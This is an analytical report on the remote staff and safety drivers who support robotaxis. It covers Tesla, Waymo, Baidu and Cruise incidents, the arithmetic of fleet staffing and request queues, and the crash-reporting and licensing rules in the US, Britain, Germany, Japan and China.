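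| Crash | What happened | Speed | Travel in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| Austin, January 2026 | The car hit a construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car hit a tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 27 cm |
| Dallas, August 2026 | The car hit a parked SUV while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
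| Austin, August 2026 | The car hit a skip in an alley while passing between it and a utility pole | 1 mph | 13 cm |

The July 2025 crash caused the only reported injury. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* says the safety monitor on board had minor injuries and did not go to hospital.

Delay alone poorly explains the Dallas and Houston crashes. In Dallas the car was moving so slowly that a 300-millisecond delay would have added only 5 centimetres of travel, so the operator more likely misjudged the gap on the screen. In Houston, according to the filing quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the stump was hidden, and a driver in the car might have hit it too. Delay could have mattered more at 8 or 9 miles per hour, but the reported descriptions don't include latency.

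A safety monitor was in the car during both the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes and had asked for the remote help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel both times. If so, the monitor had pedals and a direct view of the fence or barricade but did not prevent the crash. The monitor may have expected the remote driver to brake, just as a safety driver may wait too long for the ADS to act.

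All five crashes happened below 10 miles per hour, so Tesla's speed cap worked as designed. The cap probably limited the damage, but it did not ensure that the person driving could see what was next to the car.

### Why there is no usable crash rate

No usable public crash rate exists for remote driving. Tesla's crash reports cover only crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving leads to one. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over or how far they drive.

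The reports still give some reason for concern. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* puts Tesla's total at 36 reports, so a remote person was driving in 14% of them. Remote driving almost certainly makes up a far smaller share of Tesla's mileage, because the company uses it rarely and at low speeds. If it made up 1% of the distance, its crash rate per mile would be about 16 times that of the rest of the driving. The comparison puts remote drivers at a disadvantage because they take over only where the ADS is already stuck, often in tight spaces.

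Later counts don't solve the problem. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI, gives 43 Tesla robotaxi reports and cites the company's figure of 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. On 24 November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) still counted five remote interventions. Dividing five by 3.11 million would be meaningless because the mileage figure doesn't measure remote driving. It also leaves out trips with a safety monitor, although two of the crashes happened on such trips.

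Even finding the crashes is difficult. The report on the Houston crash was the first in which Tesla marked the driver as "remote", so a search for that label would have missed the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes. IIHS (2026), the insurers' research institute, asked NHTSA in April to separate remote driving from remote assistance in this part of the form and to require companies to report their monthly mileage. No one could calculate a crash rate for remote driving, though, unless companies also reported how many of those miles a remote person drove.

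Companies like Vay may not appear in these data. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes an order that covers certain crashes involving an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance. A crash appears to fall outside the order if a person is steering and braking remotely and neither kind of system is involved, even if the driving seat is empty.

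## One remote team for many vehicles

A remote driver can control only one car at a time, but an agent who gives advice can help dozens of cars in turn, because each drives itself between requests. This works well when the cars need help at different times, but a power cut or a network fault can make hundreds of them need help at once.

### Answering requests and watching continuously

Remote agents at Waymo and Zoox act only when a car sends a request. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its staff watch a queue of these requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them. None of the seven companies that wrote to Markey promises that a person will notice a car's mistake unprompted.

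Continuous supervision of many cars would be hard to guarantee. In the earlier example of a van 50 metres ahead, a car travelling at 35 miles per hour has to start braking within about 2 seconds. If a supervisor needs one second to recognise the problem and press a stop button, and the network adds 0.3 seconds, that leaves 0.7 seconds to look at the right screen. A supervisor who rotates through ten screens, spending one second on each, would see the problem in time in about 17% of cases. With 43 screens, the figure falls to 4%. These figures are illustrative and assume a supervisor who never tires, but people's attention fades during a long watch.

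The same supervisor could easily catch a problem that lasts for minutes, such as a car stuck behind a lorry, because checking even 43 screens takes less than a minute. Remote supervision of a fleet is therefore much better for finding stranded cars than for preventing collisions.

Software can help by highlighting the car that needs attention. The supervisor then responds to alerts, much like an agent who answers requests, and will miss whatever the software misses. A second detection system that works independently of the ADS might catch some of the ADS's errors, but the company could also connect that system directly to the brakes.

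### How many cars one person can help

Engineers who design teams of robots call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a car drives for 21 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can help 42 other cars before the first needs help again, or 43 in all. This is an upper limit, because the agent would have to work without a break and no two requests could overlap.

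The interaction time has to include the time the agent needs to understand the scene, because an agent who has not been watching the car does not know what happened before the request. If that time adds 15 seconds to each 30-second interaction, the fan-out drops from 43 to 29.

In February 2026, Waymo had 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The real workload could be lighter, because some of the vehicles would have been parked or charging, or heavier, because the 70 includes Waymo's event response team, which also deals with collisions and the police. Both figures come from Waymo's letter, in which the company treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

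Those numbers also limit how often agents can answer requests from cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips and driving 4 million miles a week, so agents could answer at most about 3.5 requests per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate, which Waymo keeps secret, must be lower because agents spend part of their shifts waiting. This ceiling is rough because the 30 seconds is an assumption.

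Waymo says its cars are making fewer requests per mile and that it will adjust its staffing to match. If it reaches its reported target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, keeping February's ratio of agents to vehicles would require about 467 agents on duty at a time. Seventy would be enough if each car needed 85% less of their time.

### Why sharing works until everyone asks at once

Averages don't show the waiting that occurs when several requests arrive together. A company can reduce this waiting by sending all requests to one shared team instead of giving each agent a fixed group of cars. The table uses standard queueing formulas and assumes that requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average.

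| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait if each agent has a fixed group of cars | Average wait if 70 agents share all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Practically none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |

The formula somewhat overestimates the waits for fixed groups because it leaves out the fact that a car already waiting doesn't send another request. The advantage of sharing is still very large. With 70 agents, someone is nearly always about to finish, so a team that is busy 80% of the time can answer almost every request immediately. This is a good reason for Waymo to return its agents to a common pool after each answer.

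The formulas assume that cars request help independently of one another. If all 3,000 cars requested help at once, 70 agents would need about 21 minutes to clear the queue, and the average wait would be almost 11 minutes. If requests arrived for ten minutes at twice the rate agents could handle, the next car would have 1,400 others ahead of it and would wait ten minutes.

Better software can make these surges worse, because a company whose cars seldom need help has good reason to employ fewer agents per car, but a power cut can still affect all the cars at once. If 20,000 cars shared 70 agents and all asked for help at the same time, the queue would take almost two and a half hours to clear, even if the agents had little to do on an ordinary day.

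Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs. This should work for rush hour but not for an event that happens once in several years. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and can call in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Offering fewer cars prevents new trips from adding to the queue, but agents must still answer requests from the cars already on the road.

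### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and agents fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo's cars can send a request even when the automated driving system could confidently proceed, so some may have been blocking the road while waiting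 for a check they didn't need.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, almost two for each of the 829 cars. Slow answers may not have caused all of these stops, because the rest of the city's traffic was also jammed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights.

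The total number of dark signals is too small to explain the backlog by itself. Even if cars had sent a request at all 7,000 and each had taken 30 seconds to answer, the requests would have kept only five or six agents busy over the 11 hours. They would have fully occupied 70 agents only if they had all arrived within 50 minutes. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, since judging a busy junction with no lights is harder than checking whether a car is empty. Perhaps only some agents were certified to answer this type of request. Stopped cars may have sent further requests, and agents had other cities to look after. Waymo could clarify what caused the backlog by publishing the number of requests per minute and how long each one waited.

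The surge also affected the people who might have cleared the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its summary of a city hearing that Waymo acknowledged delays in answering its hotline for the emergency services. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cites three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but cautions that the city's records are incomplete.

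Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A commentary published by Stanford CIS suggests that agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. If agents take requests in order of arrival, they may get to a blocked car before the one blocking it.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo's managers could have pulled the fleet off the streets sooner. But Waymo had designed the system to let cars wait for confirmation at a dark signal, so the fleet's progress depended on how many agents were free.

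Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Waymo also announced a software update to help cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", and changes to its emergency procedures and its training for the emergency services. The update addresses the cause of the surge by reducing the number of requests cars send to the remote team. But it also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are behaving unpredictably, so it is an improvement only if the ADS handles those junctions well by itself.

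A fix for dark traffic lights won't necessarily help in other emergencies. An earthquake could damage roads, mobile networks and power lines at the same time, so cars would need remote help more often while fewer of them could connect to get it. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. A simple general safeguard would be to limit how long a car waits for the remote team to answer an optional question, after which it either goes ahead cautiously or leaves the traffic lane.

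### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the city's fleet at about 400 cars, but Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000, so either a quarter or a tenth of the fleet stopped. Even a tenth is far too many cars to have stopped because of unrelated faults.

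The calls to police began at 8.57 p.m., according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. One passenger, Mr Lu, was stuck in the middle of an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, and his calls from the car's screen kept cutting off. After almost two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he didn't feel safe getting out until police and a company driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

Another passenger did get through. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that the car's screen had displayed a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. The doors worked in both cases, but that is little use to someone in the middle lane of a fast road.

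The cause is still uncertain. A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars stopped as programmed after losing contact with Baidu's cloud computers. Mr Lu's account fits this explanation, since his car could evidently still drive. The column also says that vehicles behind them ran into some of the stopped cars, which the police statement did not mention. Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

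If the column is right, extra remote agents would have made no difference in Wuhan, because the cars had lost the system agents needed to advise them. In San Francisco the connection evidently worked, but agents did not answer enough of the cars' requests. Waymo has four remote assistance centres, and if one fails, its work automatically moves to another. This protects against a fire or a local network fault, but not against a fault in software that all four centres share.

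When cars can't drive and remote staff can't reach them, someone has to go to each one. If 20 crews each took 30 minutes to reach and move a car, they would need two and a half hours to clear 100. It could take longer, because the stopped cars would delay the crews. A company that plans its roadside staff around the usual number of breakdowns can have too few people when many cars stop at once, just as it can if it plans its remote team around the usual number of requests.

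Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Service resumed in three districts about four months later, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August. FintecDaily describes an uneven restart on suburban roads. One user completed a trip, but users in another district waited a long time without getting a car.

The effects went beyond Baidu. Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for self-driving cars, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 星岛头条, and told cities to check their own safety monitoring. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they were granting authorisations again by July. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require an ADS to respond sensibly by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would directly address the apparent cause, provided that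 "sensibly" means leaving the traffic lane where possible, since a car that stops on a ring road has also responded by itself.

### After a collision

After a car hits someone, remote staff can call an ambulance, speak to passengers and the police, and help decide whether the car should move. A wrong decision about moving the car, whether by the person or the software, can do serious harm.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, and the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the automated driving system had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

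In this case, pulling over made a survivable collision much worse, although it is often the right response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane. Covering 20 feet at no more than 7 miles per hour takes at least two seconds, and probably nearer four from a standing start. In that time, a remote agent would have had to receive the alert, understand the scene and send a stop command. An agent could have prevented the dragging more reliably if the car had needed permission to move after the collision.

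California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said, among other things, that Cruise had not told it about the car's second movement at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

Waymo's letter to Markey shows that its cars can move without an agent's permission. When a car detects a collision, an alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm it, but the car "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". The car therefore need not wait in traffic for an agent, but it could drag someone if the ADS misjudges what it has hit or where that person is now.

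According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old schoolgirl in Santa Monica in January 2026 and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The girl got up and walked to the kerb. The remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

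That order of events is safer, but the preliminary account does not explain why the car waited or give times for the call and the move. The car may have detected a pedestrian, an agent may have told it to wait, or there may have been another reason. The girl was visible on the pavement, so the agent had an easier decision than an agent would have had in the Cruise case, where the person was underneath the car and perhaps out of view of its cameras.

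A collision also occupies an agent for much longer than an ordinary request does. Someone has to stay in contact with the emergency services, and Waymo's event response team also collects data for regulators and arranges towing. If one collision occupies an agent for an hour, it takes as much time as 120 requests of 30 seconds. A disaster that caused several collisions would therefore leave fewer experienced agents available just as other requests were increasing.

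### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because of incidents that appear to have begun with mistakes by the cars. The DMV's explanation in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) refers to repeated entries into active construction zones and an attempt to pass a highway patrol traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The explanation doesn't mention remote staff.

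*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the traffic break to 6 November, the day after three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost and so a weak source, says that several officers had to block the car's path and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

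This does not show what Waymo's agents were doing. Most likely, the cars failed to recognise the closure and the traffic break, so they never sent the agents a request. But a car may have sent a request and received a wrong or late answer, as happened in Austin and San Francisco. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published the requests.

A remote team could still help after the first mistake. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one mishandles a road closure, the next may too. If a company detected the first car's error, staff could keep the rest of the fleet off that stretch of road, which would protect them without anyone watching each car. This might have stopped the second and third Waymos on Route 101, depending on how far apart the cars were, but the published accounts don't include that detail. According to the California DMV, the state's 2026 rules also let emergency services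 order driverless cars to leave an area and stay out.

Scripps News reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo went further than the order required and paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show, according to CBS News, that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, a condition that hiring more remote agents would not meet.

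## What the law requires of each arrangement

California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations. The DMV can limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which cars may drive, so it could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service running. If a company is still testing, the DMV can also order a safety driver back on board.

Other duties apply before anything goes wrong. Some set a performance level, such as answering a phone call within 30 seconds, while others require only a procedure, such as training. A company can give every remote agent the required training and still employ some who give wrong answers. Most of the law on safety drivers and remote staff requires procedures, and the few performance levels it sets seldom cover the help that people give to cars.

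### When a person must be on board

California's requirements depend on the company's permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company with a basic testing permit to have a test driver in the driver's seat, meaning a place inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the whole driving task. Tesla's Austin arrangement, which put an employee in the passenger seat with a stop button, would not have qualified. A separate permit allows driverless testing, and a third allows deployment.

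Before testing without a driver in California, a company must complete 50,000 miles with one. The minimum is 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles and 10,000 for vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of its 500,000 miles in other states if it gives California the same reports on them.

These figures are easy to check, but they measure experience rather than safety. American drivers average about one fatality per 100 million miles, a distance 2,000 times the minimum mileage for cars. The company must also report its crashes, hard braking and system failures, but the rules set no maximum rate for any of them, so the DMV has to judge whether the record is good enough.

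The rules opened California's roads to heavy automated trucks for the first time. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept driverless heavy trucks off the roads, and the DMV then worked on replacing its own ban with permits (Mishra, 2026).

Texas has allowed cars to drive with nobody inside since 2017. Under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial driverless services since May 2026. They certify, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Unlike California, Texas sets no minimum number of test miles.

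Germany, Japan and China allow some vehicles to run with nobody on board but require a designated person elsewhere. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving calls this person the technical supervisor. Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023 if a designated supervisor is on board or connected to the vehicle through remote monitoring equipment. Under trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in 2023, fully automated taxis may rely on remote safety staff if the city government agrees, but buses need a driver or safety operator on board.

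Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows cars with a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take over on request, and cars without one. A company running cars without a user-in-charge will need an operator's licence. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services before then.

### Who counts as the driver

A safety driver in California must obey traffic law even while the ADS is driving, except where safety requires otherwise. If the car heads for a red light, the driver has a legal duty to stop it, regardless of how much warning they had.

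When nobody is in the driver's seat, the police need someone else to hold responsible. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), but that deadline does not apply to correcting the fault.

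Texas's 2017 law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is on board. After the school bus incident in Austin, police could therefore identify the operator without deciding whether the remote agent or the driving system was more at fault.

In Britain, a user-in-charge will generally not be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and become responsible for the driving again when the time to respond to a takeover request ends. This protection would not suit a safety driver testing a prototype, whose job is to catch errors even when the car has not requested a takeover.

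Remote driving is legally simpler, because a person is steering and braking. Germany's remote-driving ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, treats the person driving remotely as the vehicle's driver. The technical supervisor of an autonomous vehicle is not its driver, because the ADS performs the driving task.

### What a remote person may do

In California, a remote assistant may give advice, change the vehicle's goals, or tell the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition. Only a remote driver may do any of the driving.

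Companies helped to shape this boundary by objecting that the California DMV's draft definitions did not match industry standards. The DMV changed both definitions to follow SAE's terminology, which makes the rules easier to apply across companies, but some tools are still hard to classify. Tesla's staff would clearly be remote drivers when they steer a stuck car. It is less clear whether Waymo's agents would be when they use a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder. If the DMV considered that remote driving, those agents would need individual permits.

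Remote assistants and remote drivers must both be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also follow instructions from the emergency services. The law sets no time limit for using the stop command, so the requirement cannot guarantee that an agent will use it soon enough. In the Cruise crash, for example, the agent would have had only a few seconds to stop the vehicle.

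A company testing without a driver must continuously monitor each vehicle's status and its communication link, using a backup network. Software can check that both are working. The duty does not require remote supervision, in which a person watches the road for errors that the ADS has missed.

In Japan, a remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated driving if it is not. In Germany, the technical supervisor must assess manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, approve them where appropriate, and switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals a need. If the vehicle loses its connection, it must reach a minimal risk condition on its own. These duties depend largely on signals from the vehicle, so they would do little to catch errors that the vehicle does not signal.

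### Licences, training and staffing

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* holds remote staff in commercial services to the same standards as those in tests. Remote drivers face nearly the same checks as safety drivers, but remote assistants face far fewer.

| California requirement | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years | Held for at least three years | Valid licence |
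| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Same as for safety drivers | No standard |
| Individual DMV permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | The system's limits, defensive driving and recovery from hazards | Training and certification for each type of task | Training and certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Limits on hours for heavy vehicles | The company must describe how it will reduce fatigue; limits on hours for heavy vehicles | No specific rule |

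These rules set qualifications and procedures, not performance levels. Remote staff must pass an assessment, but each company designs its own and decides what counts as a pass. The rules do not require a company to show what share of errors its safety drivers catch or how often its agents answer correctly.

The training rule for safety drivers requires instruction that matches a driver's experience to the maturity of the software. This fits Koopman and Osyk's view that supervision gets harder as the software's mistakes become rarer, but the company decides what training each driver needs.

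Remote assistants must hold a valid driving licence, but the rule doesn't specify an American one, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify. Read literally, the rule would stop Motional's few unlicensed agents with disabilities from advising cars in California, however accurately they answered.

Germany's 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. That may help them understand a fault, but they can still misread a street scene.

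California sets no ratio of remote staff to vehicles, but a company must explain how it assigns requests and decides how many agents should be available. China's guidelines set a minimum of one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis.

At China's ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February, instead of 70. If every car sent a 30-second request at the same moment, 1,000 people could answer them all in 90 seconds, while 70 would take about 21 minutes. But most of the 1,000 would have little to do on an ordinary day. A legal limit on how long cars may wait for help would address the delay more directly and let companies choose between more staff and better software.

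### Response times

California sets time limits for companies to respond to the emergency services. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates these provisions from 1 July 2026. A company must answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through the car's two-way voice system.

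These are performance levels that an official can check with a stopwatch. They address a real problem, since Waymo acknowledged delays on its emergency hotline during San Francisco's power cut. In a similar event, though, a company might meet the limit by moving agents from handling the cars' requests to answering officials' calls, which would leave the cars waiting longer.

When emergency officials close an area, a company must, within two minutes, tell its fleet to leave or avoid it. The limit does not apply to how long the cars take to leave. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour could go more than a mile in those two minutes, and one stuck behind a fire engine might not be able to leave.

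California sets no comparable time limit for answering a request from a car. A company must describe its response times in the safety case it submits for driverless testing or deployment, including its average and maximum latency. It must also explain how it tested that its operations work despite the delay. Each company can therefore choose its own limit, which was one of the problems Senator Markey's inquiry found.

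A company must support its safety case with evidence, but the DMV asks for a description of that evidence rather than all of it because, the department explained, the full material could be very long and highly technical. The DMV may consult outside experts, who would need more than a description to test a claim such as "our software rejects unsafe advice", and it can request further information.

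UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, sets a clearer time limit for people in the driving seat of a Level 3 car. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre, though it may act sooner after a severe failure. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above, so the 10-second wait leaves time for slower drivers.

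The United Nations has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which a working group endorsed in January 2026 and sent forward for a vote in June. The draft relies heavily on safety cases, audits of a company's safety management and reports on vehicles in use, which means much of it sets procedures. A UN regulation takes effect only in countries that apply it.

### Who pays for a crash

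California requires a company testing automated vehicles to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This makes it more likely that an injured person will be paid, but it does not determine whether the safety driver, the remote agent or the software caused the crash.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for a crash that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim does not need to prove that the software or a remote agent was at fault. The insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for most crashes regardless of fault and must have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor.

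These rules determine who pays, but public safety also depends on whether companies disclose what went wrong. Britain's 2024 act makes it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. The United States relies more on reporting orders backed by fines.

### Which crashes companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because the safety driver took over at the last moment. An attempt to engage the system also counts, even if the system does not engage. This would cover a crash like TuSimple's,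 in which the crew was trying to restart the ADS.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, that a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or that an airbag went off. For an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed a tow. These crashes count even if the automated car made no contact, as long as it may have contributed to a collision between others.

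Companies must report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit another vehicle. The federal data may therefore omit a crash in which another driver gently bumps a stationary robotaxi.

These deadlines apply to reporting and don't set a standard for how safely a vehicle must drive. Violations can bring penalties of up to $27,874 each per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series.

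### What companies can keep from the public

A company may ask NHTSA to keep only three items confidential: the name or version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA can reject the request.

The written description is the most useful of the three for judging a safety driver or remote agent. The form's entry for the type of driver can show that the driver was remote, but not whether that person steered or only gave advice. It also does not show whether a safety driver was watching the road or when they braked. Unless the company explains this in the description and lets the public read it, the person's part in the crash will probably stay unknown.

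Tesla stopped withholding the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in May 2026, but in June Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that it still regularly withheld details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. That overstates what the order allows, because Tesla cannot withhold information such as the severity of injuries. The complaint is still serious, because the unredacted entries seldom explain why a crash happened.

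After receiving 14 comments on the order, NHTSA considered changing it in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated 26 May, the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and sought approval to continue collecting the reports for three more years. It therefore did not make the change IIHS had requested, which was to separate remote driving from remote assistance.

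The agency also declined to require reports of near misses or successful automated interventions in which nothing was hit, because such reports would add to companies' work. It estimates that the current order takes companies 19,208 hours a year. The reports give early warning of defects, and NHTSA can ask a company for more information about any that look worrying. But the order does not cover wrong advice that causes no crash, as in Austin, or crashes that safety drivers prevent.

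NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give companies and campaigners another chance to argue for changes. Companies testing in California must send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and must continue to report under the June 2025 terms even if NHTSA withdraws the order. They must also keep, for three years, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

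### Cars that get stuck

California also requires monthly reports of "vehicle immobilizations" involving cars being tested without a driver. The requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect. A stop counts if the car is in a traffic lane, it cannot continue by itself, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely.

The definition covers rescues by remote drivers, about which companies have published very little, but it leaves out many delays caused by remote assistance. If a car blocked a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for an agent's answer, then drove away by itself, the stop would not count. Many of the nearly 1,600 long stops during San Francisco's power cut may have been like this.

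A report of every stop longer than two minutes in a traffic lane would show these delays, and the car's log could supply the length of each stop. The report would also include stops in ordinary traffic jams, so the company would have to record whether the car had sent a request and how long the answer took.

### Proposals in Congress

Two of Senator Markey's proposals would fill some of these gaps. On 29 January 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require NHTSA to collect data on the miles automated vehicles drive, their unplanned stops, and injuries to people inside and outside them. Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced the bill in the House in July 2025. Mileage data would allow fairer comparisons between companies, but it would provide little information about remote staff unless companies separated the miles driven with and without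 the staff's help.

After publishing his inquiry on 31 March, Markey said he would soon introduce a second bill, this one on remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026) said the bill would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the latency of their connections, and would require companies to report on their operations.

A maximum latency would set a performance level, but delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, so a single limit could be stricter than advice needs or too loose for driving. A rule on where agents work would be easy to enforce but would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, which an agent in Michigan made.

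In their June letter, Markey and Blumenthal go further and ask NHTSA to collect reports of traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles and incidents involving school buses. Those reports would have covered the Austin incident. A useful report would also include the question the car sent and the agent's answer, because the violation alone does not show whether the software or the agent was wrong.

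Companies object mainly to the burden of reporting and to comparisons they consider unfair. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, and others questioned how NHTSA defines a crash and when a company has notice of one. In California, truck companies persuaded the DMV to drop a requirement to list every route, arguing that the lists would be hard to maintain as the companies expanded. That objection is reasonable for lists that change constantly, but weaker for response times and wrong answers, which Waymo says it already measures.

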